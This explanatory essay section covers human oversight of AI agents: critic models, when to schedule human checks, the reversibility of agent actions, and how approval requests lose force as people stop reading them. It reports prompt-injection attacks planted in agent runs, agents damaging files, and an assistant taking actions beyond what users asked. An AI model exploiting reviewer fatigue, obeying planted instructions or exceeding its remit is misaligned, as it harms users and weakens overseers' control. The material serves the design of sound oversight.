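Review by a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev and a similar model with ordinary language models as judges of written work. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Systems that use Jev to decide what a language model should review may have the same problem.

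Disagreement between models can still show people which items to check, as it did for the tables of clinical trials, but it cannot reveal an error that both models make. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that needs no answer key. A tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

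### Critics that help people review

A critic can also report to a person, who decides which of its findings are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. In the formula for added accuracy, the person left the catch rate about the same and reduced the number of correct items that the review would spoil.

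AI review of code has since become routine at some companies, including the one whose developers doubled their output. The study of that company did not measure whether the AI's comments helped human reviewers find more faults.

False alarms still take up much of a person's time. In Song's experiment, only about 30% of the findings from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had planted, so the share of correct findings is probably higher. But 136 of the unmatched findings wrongly described a feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because the reviewing model's training data did not include it. A person who trusted such a finding might remove something that worked.

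Reading only the findings that the critic labels as serious helps only a little. The models from other companies gave one of their top two severity labels to 70% of the findings that matched a planted error and to 55% of those that did not. If 30 out of 100 findings were real, a person who read only the serious ones would see 21 real errors and about 38 false alarms. The share of real errors would rise from 30% to 36%, and the person would miss nine real errors.

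A finding is much easier to judge if it comes with a test. Zhang and colleagues required their critic to record what it ran and what happened, although its reports went to an agent, not a person. A programmer given the log line that the search pattern missed could confirm the fault in seconds. Similarly, a critic at the investment firm could give the analyst the page of the filing and the corrected calculation along with its objection.

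## How should a limited number of human checks be placed?

Even with a critic to collect the evidence, a person has time for only a few checks. Stopping an agent after every step can take as long as doing the work by hand. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user must then find it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem and calculate when a check saves time.

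Researchers first watched eight people supervise AI agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people checked the result on the final screen. If it was wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, then told the agent how to correct it. The agent redid the work from that point.

### The expected time of a schedule

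Suppose the user has verified the first i steps and the next check comes after step j. With the same costs for every step, the expected time needed to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the expected time from a verified step j to the end under the best schedule, so V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all choices of j. The sum covers every step m between the two checks.

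The first term is the time the user takes to confirm the state after step j. The second covers the case where everything is right and the work continues from j. The sum covers the cases where something is wrong. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects m − i steps to find it and explains the correction, and the agent redoes the j − m + 1 steps from m to j. The task then continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right, because the redone steps can fail again. If each step k succeeds with probability p_k, the chance that the first error is at m is

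P(first error at m) = p_(i+1) × … × p_(m−1) × (1 − p_m)

Each value depends on later steps in the task, so dynamic programming starts at the last step, where a check is compulsory, and works backwards, saving each answer for the next calculation. A 20-step task has 524,288 possible schedules, but the method compares only 210 values of T.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps that succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time for explaining corrections, since the user has to explain one for every error no matter when they find it.

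Start with only step 5 left to verify. The check costs one unit. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, in which case the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and the user is back in the same position:

T = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T), so T = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53

Now move back to the point where the user has verified three steps. An error at step 4 or step 5 costs three units if the next check comes after step 5, because the inspected and redone steps always add up to three. This gives

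T = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (3 + 1.53), so T ≈ 2.39

Checking after step 4 as well would take 3.06 units, so it is better to wait. Repeating the calculation from each earlier point gives the full table. Each value assumes that the user makes the same choice again if the work returns to that point after an error.

| Steps verified so far | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Best next check |
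|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.77 | 7.51 | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 | After 2 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | 5.48 | 5.90 | 6.14 | After 3 |
| 2 | | | 3.72 | 3.55 | 3.22 | After 5 |
| 3 | | | | 3.06 | 2.39 | After 5 |
| 4 | | | | | 1.53 | After 5 |

If the agent makes no mistakes, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. (The totals leave out the first run through the five steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.)

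The first check comes after only two steps because there is a 51% chance that at least one of them is wrong, compared with 35% for the other three steps combined. An existing error takes more work to repair with each further step the agent runs, so delaying a check matters most where errors are likely. Where errors are rare, most extra checks would find nothing. In a 16-step simulation with four unreliable steps in the middle, the best schedule also put its checks closer together around those steps.

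### Thirty-six seconds saved

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the model assumed 87.5%, 91% and 93% accuracy per step, respectively. Each person did every task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times.

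Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took without them. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

The saving in ordinary use could be smaller. Each person saw only one run without a mistake, but at the assumed accuracy about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks can only slow those down. Some of the other runs would contain several mistakes, which might increase the saving.

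Better agents also need fewer checks. In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it got 99% right. For an agent that reliable, a check in the middle would save time only on a much longer task.

The exact position of the checks mattered less than their number, at least when all steps were equally reliable. For each of the three tasks, Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random. The best of these used the same number of checks as the calculated schedule and took only slightly longer.

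None of this measures added accuracy. The model assumes that a check always reveals an error and that an agent never recovers from one on its own, so every task ends with a correct result and schedules differ only in how long that takes. Both assumptions are doubtful. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the user missed an error. Coding agents often repair their own mistakes, which makes an early check less valuable than it is in the model.

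Minimising expected time can favour careless reviewers. Suppose the user checking step 5 in the example notices only half of the errors. The expected time falls from 1.53 units to 1.24, because nobody spends time on the errors the user misses, but 8% of the results the user accepts are wrong.

### All or nothing on the production line

Factories face the same problem when deciding at which stages to inspect parts. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) let both the location of inspections and the share of items inspected vary. They showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when each stage inspects either every item or none, and used dynamic programming to find the cheapest plan.

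In the example of the invented investment firm, the extraction check takes about 250 minutes for each correct report gained. If avoiding a wrong report is worth more than 250 minutes of work to the firm, it should run the check on every report, and if it is worth less, on none. Checking half the reports would bring half the benefit for half the work, so it would never be the best choice.

The same rule can hold when stages branch and join, as they do when several agents work in parallel. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* shows that inspecting everything or nothing is best for such networks if costs are quasi-concave, which roughly means that mixing two plans never costs less than using the cheaper one.

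The rule of checking all items or none can fail when the budget is limited. If the firm has 17 hours and checking all the extractions takes 33, it may have to check only half of them. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* deals with such limits and allows for defects that nobody can repair. The rule also applies only when the items look alike. If disagreement between models shows which items are doubtful, checking only those can be much better than checking all or none.

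Reviewers who make mistakes complicate the choice further. A reviewer who fixes 75% of the errors but spoils 5% of the correct items improves the work only if more than about 6% of the items are wrong. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* found that the best policy at a stage usually, but not always, has one range of conditions in which to inspect and one in which not to.

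A reviewer's error rate may also change from day to day. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. People who answer an agent's questions all day are probably closer to erratic inspectors, and they tend to get worse as the number of questions grows.

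### Actions that cannot be undone

The timing model assumes that an agent can redo any step, but an agent cannot unsend an email to the wrong client. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. If nobody can undo an action, the check has to come before it.

A human check before each payment adds almost no accuracy, but it can still pay for itself. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, each wrong payment costs $50,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of them, the check saves an average of $40 per payment, which easily covers two minutes of the reviewer's time.

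In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exactly reversing an action: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a file that has a backup may meet all three. Posting something publicly fails the last one, even if the post is later deleted, because people may already have read it.

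Undoing a change can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a further decision.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, from actions that only read data to actions that can't be undone. By default, their system asks for approval at the top three levels, which cover 172 of the tools. The ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a level for actions that are harder to undo.

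The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to count how often different rules would have required approval. Some runs contained instructions planted by an attacker, and the researchers could identify the action that served the attack in 29 of those runs.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions that would have needed approval |
|---|---|---|
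| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask according to reversibility and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. It covered 11 more attack actions than asking before every change, with almost the same number of requests for approval. It covered those 11 only because it counts visiting a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not apply to other kinds of attack. The replay also ends at the request, so a person could still have approved all of these actions.

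Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which only a tiny fraction of agents' actions, such as sending an external message, were irreversible. A team could require human approval before each of these without asking for it very often, but many systems ask for approval of far more actions.

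### When people stop reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see how many users reject it.

Partway through a coding session, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers an approval request with a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic now uses it by default in place of most approval requests.

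The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment. But even if ordinary users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss most of them.

Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only six of those. Together, the classifier and testers would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

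In surveys, reviewers' attention varies with the kind of request and declines over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

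Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the request showed a command without its effect on the files in 31 cases. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

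Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action separately blocked 60% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received an average of 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the seven.

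Most people in the second group had set their rules to "ask", then approved the request. When the assistant wanted to permanently delete an old timesheet, 17 of the 29 people who saw the request allowed it, compared with 12 of 34 in the first group. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue. It does suggest that people who have set rules feel safer than they are, though Yan did not test that explanation directly.

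Showing a reviewer fewer requests should help more in long sessions. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% in the next 50, for an average of 11%. A filter that shows this person only the 20 most suspicious requests would raise the catch rate if those 20 included at least 65% of the dangerous commands. Even a perfect filter would raise it only to 17%, so the requests also have to become easier to judge.

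Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention than reviewing single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught, but it suggests that they read the plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

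### Placing the checks

A team placing its own checks should first require one before every action that can't be undone, regardless of how much accuracy that check adds. To place the remaining checks, the team needs measurements from its own system.

A team can take a random sample of finished runs, perhaps 100, and trace each wrong result to the stage where the error began. The sample has to include runs that look fine, because some of them will be wrong. If 12 of the 100 runs have an extraction error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so a small difference between stages may be due to chance.

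The next step is to correct all the errors in one stage at a time and rerun the rest, as researchers did with the captioning system. The gain in accuracy is the most that any review of that stage could add. If perfect calculations would fix only two reports in 100, the team can skip checking the calculations without finding out how good its reviewers are.

For the remaining stages, the team has to measure its reviewers. It can take the errors from the sample, which are real and already located, and mix them with correct work. Reviewers who have not seen them then check the mix under the usual time limits. The team records how many errors they catch and fix, how much correct work they spoil and how long they take. If they catch 12 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

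The team can then estimate the gain from each check and each combination of checks. The combinations matter because two checks partly do the same job. In the invented example of 100 reports, the extraction check turns 9 wrong reports into correct ones and spoils one. The final reviewer catches half of all errors and spoils 4 of the 78 correct reports. If those rates stay the same when the firm uses both, the results are:

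| Checks | Correct reports | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0 |
| Extraction only | 86 | 33 |
| Final report only | 85 | 17 |
| Both | 88.6 | 50 |

Separately, the two checks add 8 and 7 correct reports, but together they add only 10.6. Once the firm has a final reviewer, the extraction check adds 3.6 correct reports for 33 hours of work. That is about nine hours per added report, compared with about four when the extraction check is used alone. The firm might do better to give the final reviewer links to the filings and measure again what share of errors the reviewer catches.

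A team with three stages can compare all eight combinations of checked and unchecked stages, but 20 stages give more than a million combinations, and dynamic programming becomes useful. Within a single long stage, where an agent takes many similar steps, the team can use the timing model to decide how often to pause for review.

After placing the checks, the team should keep measuring the final results, not just count approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the amount of code produced under human checks does not show how deeply anyone reviewed it or how many defects escaped. The team can also plant an occasional error to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

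The team should repeat the whole exercise when the model, the documents or the reviewers change. *Dynamically determined optimal inspection strategies for serial production processes* (1992) warns that poor raw material can be disastrous in a factory that has planned its inspections for excellent material. A firm that dropped its extraction check because the model read tidy American filings well could have the same problem with its first batch of scanned filings.
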